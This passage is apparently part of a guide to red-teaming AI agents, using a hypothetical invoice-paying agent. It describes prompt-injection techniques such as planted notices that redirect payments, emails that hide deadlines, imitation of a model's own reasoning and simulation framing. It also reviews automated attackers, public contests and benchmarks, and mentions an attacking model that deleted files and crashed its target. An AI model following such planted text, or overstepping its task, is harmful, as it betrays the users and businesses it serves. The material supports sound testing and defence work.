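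If misleading summaries are rare, the tester may have to produce some in the lab to get 100. The correction allows for a different mix in the labelled sample, but the judge's error rates must be the same in that sample as in the test. Crude examples written for the purpose could make the judge seem more accurate than it is. The human labels need checking too, because *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that their errors carry over into the estimates of the judge's errors. The two people should label separately, without seeing the judge's verdict, and then discuss their disagreements.

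The tester should repeat this check when the agent gets a new model, because the new model may write differently. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of the outputs could increase a judge's miss rate for harmful ones by up to 24 percentage points. Text written to deceive the judge made some judges miss every harmful output. An agent may therefore appear secure only because its judge is easy to fool. The Arena's organisers reduced this risk by removing the attacker's text from the transcript the judge read.

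False alarms matter more when the tester counts the best of many attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) raises this problem for attacks that generate many candidates. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, 100 failed attempts will produce at least one reported success 87% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* leaves open how many of the extra successes from repeated sampling are real and how many are incoherent answers that the judge accepted. A person should read the trace behind any success that decides the result for a whole goal.

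### Whether the agent still does its work

The tester should measure ordinary work before and after each repair, using as many runs and as careful definitions as for the attacks. Suppose the invoice agent correctly paid 38 of 40 ordinary invoices with the old instructions and 30 of 40 with the new ones, passing the rest to a person. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 2.5% for this difference, so the evidence that the new instruction causes extra work is almost as strong as the evidence that it reduces theft. At these rates, staff at a company with 500 invoices a month would have to check about 125 instead of 25.

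The ordinary invoices should include those the repair is most likely to disrupt. For this instruction, they could include one from a supplier whose new account is already on file after a phone call, and one from a supplier that prints its account number with spaces. The tester should also record what happened when attacks failed. If a hostile invoice makes the agent stop processing the whole batch, no money goes to the wrong account, but an outsider can delay everyone's payments.

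Published results often leave out how many ordinary tasks the safeguards blocked by mistake, which a buyer would need to know before turning them on. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks on Claude Opus 5 with thinking on succeeded in 3.70% of attempts without safeguards and in none with the company's strongest set. The table of results has no column for tasks blocked by mistake.

Changing the payment tool should cause fewer errors on ordinary invoices than the new instruction, because the agent no longer has to decide which account to use. The agent paid all 20 ordinary invoices correctly in the earlier retest, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to 13.9%, so the company should keep counting errors after the repair goes live.

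## Automated attackers and how to check them

Software can now write an attack, try it on an agent and revise it if it fails, so a tester no longer has to reword the same invoice 50 times by hand. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's automated attacker does better than human contestants, at least when somebody else has chosen the goal. Such tools are less dependable at judging whether an attack worked than at attacking, because some judge by reading the agent's reply. It is best to try a tool on a lab with known flaws before relying on it to test a working agent.

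### Scanners, frameworks and attacking agents

A scanner sends prepared tests. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main parts of garak, NVIDIA's open-source scanner: probes, which send prompts meant to cause a particular kind of bad output, and detectors, which check the reply for it. A scanner is easy to run again after every update, but it can't follow up a promising reply because its list of prompts is fixed.

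A framework supplies parts that an operator assembles in code. Microsoft's PyRIT provides prompt collections, connections to the target, strategies for sending prompts and scorers for replies. Some of its strategies use a second model to rewrite each message based on the target's last reply. promptfoo falls between a scanner and a framework, because the operator describes the tests in a configuration file and plugins generate the attacks.

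An attacking agent starts from a goal and chooses the attacks itself. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes one built by Dreadnode, its authors' company. The operator types a request in plain English, and the agent picks from more than 45 attacks and 450 ways of altering a prompt, writes a script, runs it and sorts the results by severity. Dheekonda and colleagues argue that users of older tools spend more time building tests than attacking. Dheekonda helped create PyRIT, one of those tools, so he knows its difficulties well, but his company also offers the alternative.

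These categories overlap, since garak now includes a probe that revises its own attacks. A buyer can find out what a tool does by asking what picks the next attack after one fails.

### What PyRIT can see of an agent

In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance evaluated PyRIT against its own guide to testing agents, with GPT-4 among the targets. PyRIT did well at sending prompts in bulk, scoring the replies and logging everything, but much worse at observing what an agent does.

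| What a tester might want to know | PyRIT's support |
|---|---|
| Does the model give way over several messages? | Full |
| Does the agent misuse a tool? | Partial: PyRIT can judge what the model writes about the tool, but can't see the call |
| Does the agent's behaviour drift over a long task? | Partial: PyRIT can hold a long conversation, but doesn't detect drift |
| Has the agent's internal state changed? | None |
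| Can several agents mislead one another? | None |

In the evaluation's sample test for memory poisoning, PyRIT sends GPT-4 a chat message saying that an administrator once authorised something forbidden. The test doesn't write anything to stored memory, so it can't show whether the invoice agent would save a false account number and use it a week later.

The evaluation lists a success rate of 5% for this attack and 0% for tool misuse, from 20 prompts each. It also lists running the tests as a next step, so these figures may be only sample output. Even if they are real, 20 prompts are too few to confirm that the success rates meet the evaluation's target of less than 5%.

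An engineer can fill some of these gaps by writing custom targets and scorers for PyRIT, which could then send invoices to the test copy of the invoice agent and check the payment queue after each one. This work is worthwhile if the team is mainly concerned with what the agent does. In *Mind the Gap*, attack success rates on two older models were 24% to 60% higher when the models were calling tools, and some weaknesses appeared only in the complete agent.

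### The attack loop

Most attacking agents repeat roughly the same five steps. Against the invoice agent, they would be:

1. Mapping: the attacker gets a list of the agent's tools, either from the owner or by asking the agent.
2. Proposing: a model picks a tool, suggests a weakness and writes an attack. It might suggest that the payment tool accepts any account number.
3. Trying: the attacker sends the attack to the agent and records the response.
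4. Judging: a program or a model decides whether the attack worked.
5. Revising: after a failure, the attacking model reads the earlier attempts and writes another attack.

Automated attackers succeed much more often when they can revise their attacks. In one simulated setting, a customer-records system, the automated attacker in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) succeeded about 37% of the time at its first iteration and more than 85% within three. In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same number of queries to the target, an attacker that could learn from each reply succeeded more often than one that started afresh each time.

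AgentBreaker, which NVIDIA's Lanyado and Cohen presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, uses this loop. SC Media describes four stages: mapping the agent, looking for weaknesses, trying to exploit them and adapting after a failure. A garak probe of the same name works in much the same way. According to garak's *Agent Breaker probe*, the probe makes up to five attempts on each tool, starts a new conversation for each attempt and stops at the first success. Starting a new conversation helps because a model that has already refused tends to keep refusing. Garak scans don't include the probe by default.

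Asking an agent about its tools often works, but the agent may leave some out, so Lanyado advises asking several times in fresh conversations. The agent's owner can avoid this problem by giving the probe a complete list of tools, though the list wouldn't reveal the invoice agent's unused permission to edit supplier records.

Lanyado and Cohen also had trouble with the attacking model. It deleted files on the first agent they scanned and crashed the agent, so they restricted later attacks to harmless proofs. This precaution is useful even in a contained lab. At other times the model refused to write an attack, and the scanner skipped the tool. A report should list every skipped tool as untested, or readers will assume the tool resisted attack.

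### Two success rates for AgentBreaker

Lanyado and Cohen wanted a small open model that could attack as well as the largest commercial ones. They used AI to create 500 profiles of imaginary agents, such as an HR assistant with a few tools. They combined each profile with three reply styles and three security levels to make 4,500 mock agents, then kept the 1,000 that differed most. Attack runs on these agents produced about 5,000 training examples.

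They tested the result on 30 agents and reported two measures:

exploit success rate = vulnerable tools successfully exploited ÷ vulnerable tools

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attacks sent

| Attacking model | Exploit success rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.2% | 16.1% |
| NVIDIA's open model after training | 66.1% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.1% | — |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.4% | 14% |
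| NVIDIA's open model before training | 52.4% | — |

A dash means that SC Media gives no separate figure. The exploit success rate is much higher because a tool counts as exploited however many attempts the attack took. That rate is more useful to an owner who wants to know which tools need repair, while the attack success rate gives a better idea of how many attempts a success takes.

Training clearly improved the open model, but the two-point gap between it and Claude Opus 4.5 is too small to rank them. If the 30 agents had 100 vulnerable tools between them, the gap would be two tools. A team that runs garak's probe with its default settings shouldn't expect these results, because the default attacking model is gpt-oss-120b, not the one Lanyado and Cohen trained.

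They put the average cost of a scan at about $0.69 with a commercial model and $0.007 with the small one, which is consistent with their claim that the small model costs 75 to 125 times less. However, their chart seems to compare both models with the untrained one, and the trained model costs 1.4 times as much to run as the untrained one, so the real saving may be closer to 54 to 89 times. For a company with 150,000 agents, the difference is about $100,000 per round of scans. The company with one invoice agent would save only 68 cents, so it should choose whichever model finds more flaws, unless it wants to keep the agent's details in-house.

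The judge also needed correcting. The attacking model once asked the agent to print "hello world", and the judge counted this harmless request as a successful exploit because the agent complied. Lanyado and Cohen then made the judge look for a harmful effect. The public probe still relies on a model's reading of the reply, and garak's *Agent Breaker detectors* count a "partial" verdict as a success if the judge is confident enough, so the tester should still confirm each reported success in the payment queue.

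### What Dreadnode's 85% includes

Dheekonda and colleagues had their agent attack Llama Scout, a language model from Meta, with 68 goals, from writing ransomware to writing a biased job advertisement. The operator wrote no code, and in about three hours the agent ran 674 attacks, some of which took many attempts, and reported a success rate of 85%.

The breakdown of results in the same paper doesn't support the 85% rate. It lists 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals, so the model complied at least partly in 62% of the attacks. The 573 "findings" do equal 85% of the 674 attacks. If each finding comes from a separate attack, at least 152 of them must be refusals, and the paper lists exactly 152 findings of low severity. The rates for the three types of attack are 96%, 100% and 100%, which can't average to 85%, so they may be percentages of goals instead of attacks.

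The best single figure is therefore 59.5%, the share of full jailbreaks. Even that depends on a judge, and the same model, Moonshot AI's Kimi, both wrote the attacks and judged them. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that he chose Kimi because more cautious models refuse to write such attacks. *Agent Hacks Agent* (Mao, Zheng and Wang, 2026) criticises current tools for optimising for success as scored by a judge. Using one model for both roles makes this problem worse, because it may have the same blind spots when judging attacks as when writing them.

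Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* lists further limits. Llama Scout is a mid-size model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about newer and larger models. The three hours covered only part of what the tool can do, and a full assessment takes days. Nobody formally compared the agent with human experts, so the "weeks to hours" in the paper's subtitle is the company's estimate.

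The goals also concern harmful text. Dreadnode's tool includes attacks on tools and MCP servers, but this study didn't use them, so it provides no evidence that the agent could redirect a payment.

Dheekonda did not tell Meta about the results before publishing them, although the paper reproduces harmful outputs such as working attack code. He said the work was meant for awareness and research. A tester working for a client would need to settle disclosure questions like this before starting.

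### Testing an agent in its own environment

Red Hat's MiDojo lets testers attack the agent that a company will deploy. AgentDojo requires a tester to rebuild the agent's surroundings inside the benchmark. MiDojo leaves the agent where it is and puts a layer of fake tools between it and the real ones, according to Red Hat Developer (August 2026). If the agent uses MCP, the fake tools sit on a stand-in MCP server, and the agent doesn't change.

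For each call, the fake tool can pass the request to the real tool, add hostile text to the result, record the call without carrying it out, or combine these. With the invoice agent, a tester could let the supplier lookup return real test records, add a false notice to one of them, and record any payment request that follows without carrying it out. The attacks come from a separate library labelled with OWASP's agentic risks, and testers can add garak's probes.

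MiDojo scores security and usefulness separately. It also checks whether the hostile text reached the agent. If the agent never opened the altered record, the result is "not applicable" and doesn't count as successful resistance.

If MiDojo captures a payment request with a fake tool, the tester learns that the agent asked for the wrong payment, but not whether the real payment service would have accepted it. The tester can find out by calling that service directly in the test copy. The tester also needs to check which requests MiDojo forwards, because a forwarded payment will move real money if the agent is connected to the live bank. MiDojo was still being prepared for a developer preview in August, and the announcement includes no test results.

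### Checking a tool on planted flaws

Suppose a team plants 12 flaws in its copy of the invoice agent and runs an automated attacker against it. The attacker produces 15 reports. Eight each correctly describe a different planted flaw, three are duplicates, and four are wrong.

recall = distinct planted flaws found ÷ flaws planted = 8 ÷ 12 = 67%

precision = distinct correct reports ÷ all reports = 8 ÷ 15 = 53%

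Recall shows how much the tool misses, and precision shows how much of the team's reading time the tool wastes. Counting the three duplicates as correct would raise precision to 73%, so the team should decide how to treat duplicates before the run. AgentBreaker's exploit success rate is a form of recall, because its denominator is the number of vulnerable tools.

The team should list the planted flaws, with the evidence that would prove each one, before anyone sees the tool's output. It should also check reports that match nothing on the list, since the copy may have a real flaw that nobody planted. Then the team should run the tool on the repaired copy, where any report of a planted flaw is a false alarm. Because results vary between runs, the team should run the tool several times and record both the average recall and the number of flaws found at least once.

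A test with 12 flaws can expose a poor tool, but it is too small to rank two good ones. If the 12 were a random sample of similar flaws, the 95% Wilson interval for the recall of a tool that found eight would run from 39% to 86%. A rival that found ten might be no better.

Matching reports to flaws takes judgement, and the team can practise on existing data. PentesterLab (2026) recommends EthiBench, which contains 108 descriptions of vulnerabilities and 999 findings from agents, including duplicates and false positives.

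Public labs are convenient for a first trial, but their solutions are public too. Damn Vulnerable MCP Server's solutions, for example, may be in a model's training data. The model could then recognise the lab from a tool's name and repeat the published attack. Changing the flags doesn't prevent this, because the same attack can retrieve the new ones. An automated attacker with internet access could also look up the solution during the run.

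To check whether an automated attacker is relying on memory of a public lab, the team can build a private version with new tool names, different data and the same kinds of flaw in other places. If the attacker finds 11 of 12 flaws in the public lab and 5 of 12 in the private one, memory probably explains much of its public score. The private flaws should be about as hard to find as the public ones, because otherwise the score may drop only because the flaws are better hidden.

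Recognising familiar patterns can be useful. ProjectDiscovery's *Watching Agents Work* reports that models' guesses almost always worked in its security tests and cost less than systematic exploration. Working systems also have common flaws, so a tool that guesses well will find some of them. It may do badly on a flaw that depends on the company's own rules, such as the phone call before a change of bank details, so the private lab should include such a flaw.

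### People and automated attackers compared

The fairest comparisons give automated and human attackers the same task. *AIRTBench* (2025) gives a model the description and starter code that human participants receive on Crucible, Dreadnode's challenge platform, and measures the share of challenges for which the model submits the correct flag. People have already checked that the challenges are solvable. Help Net Security reports that autonomous agents have since solved most challenges in studies of this kind, and more efficiently than human operators. But each challenge comes with a stated goal and a flag that confirms success, whereas on a paid test someone has to decide what would count as harm.

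OpenAI's GPT-Red is a more direct rival to people who attack agents. Wallace and colleagues trained it against several models at once, rewarding the attacker for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. With only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks.

OpenAI then took scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, removed the human attacks and asked GPT-Red to write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded far more often than the human contestants. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly equalled the humans with a single attack and no access to the target, and did better when it could test its drafts. GPT-Red and the contestants could also test their attacks before submitting them, so GPT-Red's success rate should be compared with that of the contestants' submitted attacks. OpenAI ran this comparison itself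 and uses GPT-Red to train its own models, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

GPT-Red also attacked a working system, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This is good evidence that an attack developed in a simulation can work on the real system. However, people chose the three goals and built the simulation.

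Wallace and colleagues say their result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people at everything, because people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack. That advantage may not last, since GPT-Red found on its own that a target may follow hostile text written to resemble the target's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues found this independently. Dheekonda, an experienced practitioner, thinks skilled people are still better at long and subtle reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, new combinations of flaws, and systems with little history of attacks. His study didn't test this opinion.

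### What remains for the tester

Some people expect automation to take over most of the penetration tester's job. An attacking agent can try hundreds of variations overnight and repeat them after every update, and it already solves many of the exercises beginners train on. If they are right, a company that now pays for a yearly test could run one every week with a single operator. Testers who mostly reword known attacks are at real risk of losing work.

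Others think these tools make experts more productive but do not replace them. The Cloud Security Alliance says this of PyRIT, and even Padmakumar and colleagues, who train automated attackers, consider human red teaming a key component of evaluation. Someone still has to get permission, decide what the tool may touch and recognise which results would hurt the business. Help Net Security expects the valuable skill to become triage, or deciding which of several hundred findings are real and worth fixing. Dreadnode's 232 "critical" findings in three hours show how much there can be to sort through.

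The second view fits the evidence better for now, because people gave the successful tools their goals. It also fits the flaws testers find. NVIDIA's red team found four recurring problems in the agents it assessed: missing access control, tools that could run arbitrary code, no limits on outbound network traffic, and secrets stored in plain text. A person with access to the configuration can check for all four directly. A tool that only sends messages may exploit one of them but report it as a prompt injection, which may lead the developer to choose the wrong fix.

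Once the tester has mapped the invoice agent and called its payment tool directly, the automated attacker could run each night on the hostile invoices while a script checks the payment queue. Each morning, the tester would read the traces of every success and a sample of the failures, then choose the next night's goals. A beginner should do some attacks by hand first, because false findings are hard to recognise until you have seen real ones.

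## What public contests and benchmarks show about agents

A private test of the invoice agent covers the tools and permissions the company uses, but perhaps only two people attack it, and the result can't show whether another model would have done better. In a public contest, hundreds of strangers attack the same models in the same scenarios. They try more ideas than one team could, and the models' scores can be compared, but the scenarios are simulations and don't test the company's own agent.

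Participants in two large 2025 contests successfully attacked every model entered. 2026 models resist attacks much better, at least in tests their makers report. Scores from fixed attacks don't reliably show what a persistent attacker can do.

### The 2025 agent challenge

The security company Gray Swan ran the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents running on 22 models, without knowing which model they were attacking.

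Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent rules to follow and simulated tools, and gave the participant a harmful goal, such as getting another patient's medical records. Participants could message the agent or plant text in material it would read. Automated judges gave quick verdicts, and human experts could review appeals.

The prizes totalled $171,800. Gray Swan set aside $10,000 in prizes for over-refusals, in which an agent turns down a legitimate request. This gave participants a reason to look for models that were safe only because they refused too much. The ten most successful participants were also eligible for fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute.

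Zou and colleagues report that more than 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and that every model failed in every scenario at least once. The paper's overall success rate is 12.7%. It divides by user sessions rather than attempts, which probably explains much of the difference. Text planted in material the agent reads succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for typed messages, so a tester who only chats with an agent may miss its main weakness.

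More capable models weren't reliably safer. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities, for example, but differed substantially in how well they resisted attacks.

The organisers turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which Anthropic has since used in a system card. They replayed the attacks on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten, most models failed in nearly all of them. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which weren't in the contest. This is better evidence of widespread vulnerability than the high failure rates, which are unsurprising for attacks that had already worked on at least one model.

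### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's next large contest, whose results came out in March 2026, allowed attacks only through planted text. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. Eighteen scenarios involved agents with tools such as email or shopping, and 15 involved coding agents. In the other eight, the agent operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

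In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted marketing email causes the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

Thirty-two scenarios used both a program that checked the agent's actions and a model that judged its final answer. Seven used only the program, and two used only the model, so the results for those two depend entirely on the model's judgment of the answer.

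Dziemian and colleagues found attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, which exclude four from a trial round, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate over thousands of attempts on each model, so participants showed no sign of running out of effective attacks.

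Attacks succeeded most often against agents with tools (4.8%), then computer-use agents (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from transcripts of real coding agents, and suggest that these scenarios were more like the models' safety training. If so, the other scenarios may exaggerate the danger in realistic work.

The Arena's lower rates don't prove that agents had improved since the spring. The two contests used different models, scenarios and denominators, and most Arena attacks also had to stay hidden to count.

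### Which attacks transfer

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked on other weak models 25% to 64% of the time but never on Opus 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues favour the explanation that attacks on strong models exploit a general weakness in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models use simpler tricks. Selection may also contribute, since an attack that beats a well-defended model is likely to be well made in other ways. The sample of 44 attacks is also small, especially if some are near-copies by the same person.

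For a tester, the source of an attack collection matters more than its size. Opus 4.5 failed on only 2.5% of the 2,679 attacks, or about 67. Of the 44 attacks that had succeeded against it before, at least half succeeded again, accounting for roughly a third or more of its failures. A buyer who tests a strong model only with attacks that worked on weak models will overestimate its safety.

### How far to trust the Arena's rates

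The Arena's participants knew more than an outsider would, but had only one turn per attack. The organisers also made attacks easier by asking model providers to turn off their filters. Most of the models ran with extended thinking disabled.

Effort was also uneven, since participants chose their own targets and a few skilled people contributed many of the successes. Most models had 130 to 160 attackers each, which makes the broad ranking more credible, but small differences between models may reflect who attacked them. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they were.

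Imitating the model's own reasoning was the most successful strategy, with a success rate of 4.3%. Telling the model to suspend its safety checks worked almost as well, as did promising rewards or threatening punishments. These rates are only about one percentage point above the Arena's average, so an attack's strategy is a weak predictor of whether it will work.

One template, which presented the situation as a simulation, did much better. With small changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. One participant wrote all 63 attacks based on it. A good argument for having hundreds of testers is that a company that hires three could easily miss an idea like this.

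### Newer models and real products

The Arena's models are now out of date, and Gray Swan has held further rounds. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists one round in the first quarter of 2026 and others in April, June, July and August. The scores below are for newer models and come from a Gray Swan benchmark for indirect prompt injection. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes them from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.

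| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Anthropic chose to publish this comparison, and its own models lead it. The improvement is still probably real, because on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded within ten attempts about a third of the time. The attacks in that test may have been harder to resist, so the two figures can't be used to measure the size of the improvement.

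Developers can also block a particular attack technique without making a model much safer overall. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, imitating the model's reasoning worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Gray Swan results, however, GPT-5.6 Sol is barely better than GPT-5.5.

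The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in Anthropic's tests of 129 browser scenarios. If the 129 were a random sample of similar scenarios, the true share where an attack would work could still be as high as 2.3%. Anthropic ran those tests in its own software, so another company's browser agent may not do as well with the same model.

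In a smaller public contest, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his working assistant, an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and none succeeded, according to Willison (2026). The contest cost $500 in model charges, and Google suspended the assistant's account because so many emails arrived. The result is encouraging, but participants averaged only about three attempts each. Willison still wouldn't deploy an agent where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

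Contests that test models also leave out the harness, where some of the worst flaws are. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes how Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, attacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In Anthropic's case, one part of the harness approved a command that looked safe, and another published its output, which contained secrets. Google's harness failed to enforce a restriction the operator had set. Google's advisory covering that flaw has the maximum severity score of 10.

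Anthropic fixed each flaw Meged reported and paid a bounty for each round of findings, but he kept finding other ways to get the secrets. Anthropic's payments and Google's advisory are good evidence that the flaws were real, even though Meged builds automated attackers for a living and so benefits from the publicity.

Gray Swan has started to include the harness, with a three-week bug bounty that offers prizes for indirect prompt injection against production agents. Reflection, one of the bounty's sponsors, describes it as the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far. Reflection wrote this while the bounty was still under way, so the claim was about its design and not its findings.

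### AgentDojo and the limits of a fixed attack

A contest takes weeks and many participants, but a developer can run a reusable benchmark overnight on every new version of an agent. AgentDojo, from 2024, became a common choice partly because it scores the user's task and the attacker's separately, and an agent can complete both in the same run. Its default attack is a fixed message in which the attacker poses as the user and asks the agent to complete another task first. Researchers can substitute stronger attacks, as CAISI did.

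Reflection, an AI developer, ran AgentDojo's tasks and default attack in its own harness, with 949 attacked runs per model. It then repeated the test after adding a short policy to the agent's instructions, telling the agent to treat tool results as data and ignore any instructions in them. The last column shows results for ordinary work, without attacks or the policy.

| Model | Attacks succeeding | With the policy | Ordinary tasks completed |
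|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2% | 0.3% | 60.8% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 87.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 75.3% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 83.5% |

This attack no longer distinguishes between the best models. Nemotron's rate is low partly because it often fails to act at all. The policy seems to have almost eliminated Inkling's vulnerability, but the attack stayed the same throughout.

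Gray Swan's automated attacker made up to 200 attempts in each scenario against Beam, Reflection's own model. Individual attempts at prompt injection rarely worked, but Reflection says a persistent search could find a working attack in most scenarios across several kinds of test, including prompt injection.

A model's ranking can also change with the tasks. Beam and Muse Glimmer both had rates of about 3% on the AgentDojo tasks. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that Reflection ran with the same attack, Beam's rate was 3.6% and Muse Glimmer's was 17%.

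### Defences that passed their tests

The best-known evidence against fixed tests is *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in October 2025. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using human attackers as well as automated search and training methods, and raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

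The invoice agent's developer might collect 500 hostile invoices, train a filter on 400 of them and test it on the other 100. The filter could block all 100 because they resemble the ones it was trained on. But an attacker whose first invoice is blocked will write one unlike them, and can keep trying until one gets through.

Attackers with that much patience and computing power may be rare, and the invoice agent's owner could also limit how often a stranger can try. That limit is a separate defence, so a developer who relies on it should test it too.

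Some newer defences resist attacks better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PIPETTE, a system from three universities that trains an agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. On the AgentDojo benchmark, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their text around 250 times succeeded in up to 10% of 40 scenarios. The researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had worked there against an unprotected model, so 10% is a good result, though it was reported by the team that built PIPETTE.

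The same study found that a larger collection of attacks can be less useful for training. Researchers trained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks from one tool and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. Against new attacks, the first copy failed in up to 19 of 40 scenarios and the second in up to 11. Chance could explain a gap that size, but the pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. The researchers attribute it to tools that keep rewording the same trick.

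The figure of 1.8 million attempts in the 2025 challenge may overstate how many different attacks were tried. The Arena's organisers removed only exact duplicates from their totals, so an attack with one changed word counted again.

### AgentRedBench

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, June 2026) is designed to avoid fixed attacks. A model writes a new attack for each run and gets up to five tries, with comments from a judge after each failure. The benchmark has 215 scenarios involving 24 business services, such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Dingeto and Leeney work for StackOne, a software vendor, and also present their own filter.

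The attacks are subtle. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to update a customer's record and email a summary to the account owner. A note in the record says that summaries now go to a different address, and the agent sends the summary there. The note looks like a routine change of contact details and doesn't tell the agent to ignore its instructions.

Without a filter, attacks succeeded in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of the eight models, and in 81% against Gemini 3 Flash. Two of the five attack types almost never worked on any model, because the user in those scenarios had set an explicit limit, such as updating only a description. Setting limits may therefore help, though few people will think to add one to every request.

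The high rates partly reflect how Dingeto and Leeney chose the scenarios. They started with 1,731 and kept only those in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had at least partly failed. Because of this selection, and because they count partial successes, they treat the rates as upper bounds and rely on the ranking of the models. But the selection also affects the ranking, because it makes Haiku look worse relative to the other models. Haiku's 79.5% is therefore weak support for their view that differences in training explain the gap between Haiku and Sonnet.

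Haiku also wrote the attacks and judged them. GPT-5.4 rejudged 178 of the attempts and agreed with Haiku 92% of the time on whether harm occurred, so the judging is less of a concern. It is also unclear how much the adaptive attacker adds. In a small comparison, revising each attack after a failure raised success by about 8 points more than retrying without revision, but the 95% interval ranges from a 4-point fall to a 21-point rise.

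The filter cut successful attacks on Haiku from 87% to 11% in scenarios where an attack had already worked. Although the benchmark is dynamic, Dingeto and Leeney tested the filter by replaying the same attack text, and no attacker revised it to get past the filter. The result might therefore not hold against attackers who adapt, as happened with the defences tested in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

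### Whether to publish the attacks

If researchers publish a test in full, anyone can check the judge, find mistakes and learn from the attacks. In Microsoft's email contest, for example, participants attacked specific defences between December 2024 and February 2025 (*Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, 2025). The organisers then published the attacks and the contest code with *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a paper that some of the prize-winners co-wrote.

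Criminals can read published attacks, and the attacks can enter the training data of later models, as the solutions to public labs can. Dingeto and Leeney withhold their 215 scenarios mainly to keep them out of training data. They publish their code and filter so that others can build similar scenarios, but anyone who wants an official score has to ask the maintainers to run the test.

The maintainers return an overall success rate without the trace for each scenario. A company that scores 60% can't see which mistakes its agent made or challenge a wrong verdict. It has to trust a vendor whose own filter has the best results in the paper.

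The Arena's organisers published the environment but only 95 of the attacks. They gave the full data to the UK and US government institutes, and gave each participating AI company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. The 95 public attacks all come from Qwen, and the organisers chose ones that hadn't worked on any closed model. A company that tests a closed model with them should therefore expect a score close to zero and would learn very little. The attacks that worked on the strongest models would be much more useful to the company, but also to criminals.

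Gray Swan also has a commercial reason to keep attacks private. *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, published in a regional edition of Forbes, reports that the company uses contest data to train the automated attacker and the filter it sells. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models it ranks. Andy Zou of Gray Swan argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security. The evidence supports him, though his company sells an alternative to those benchmarks.

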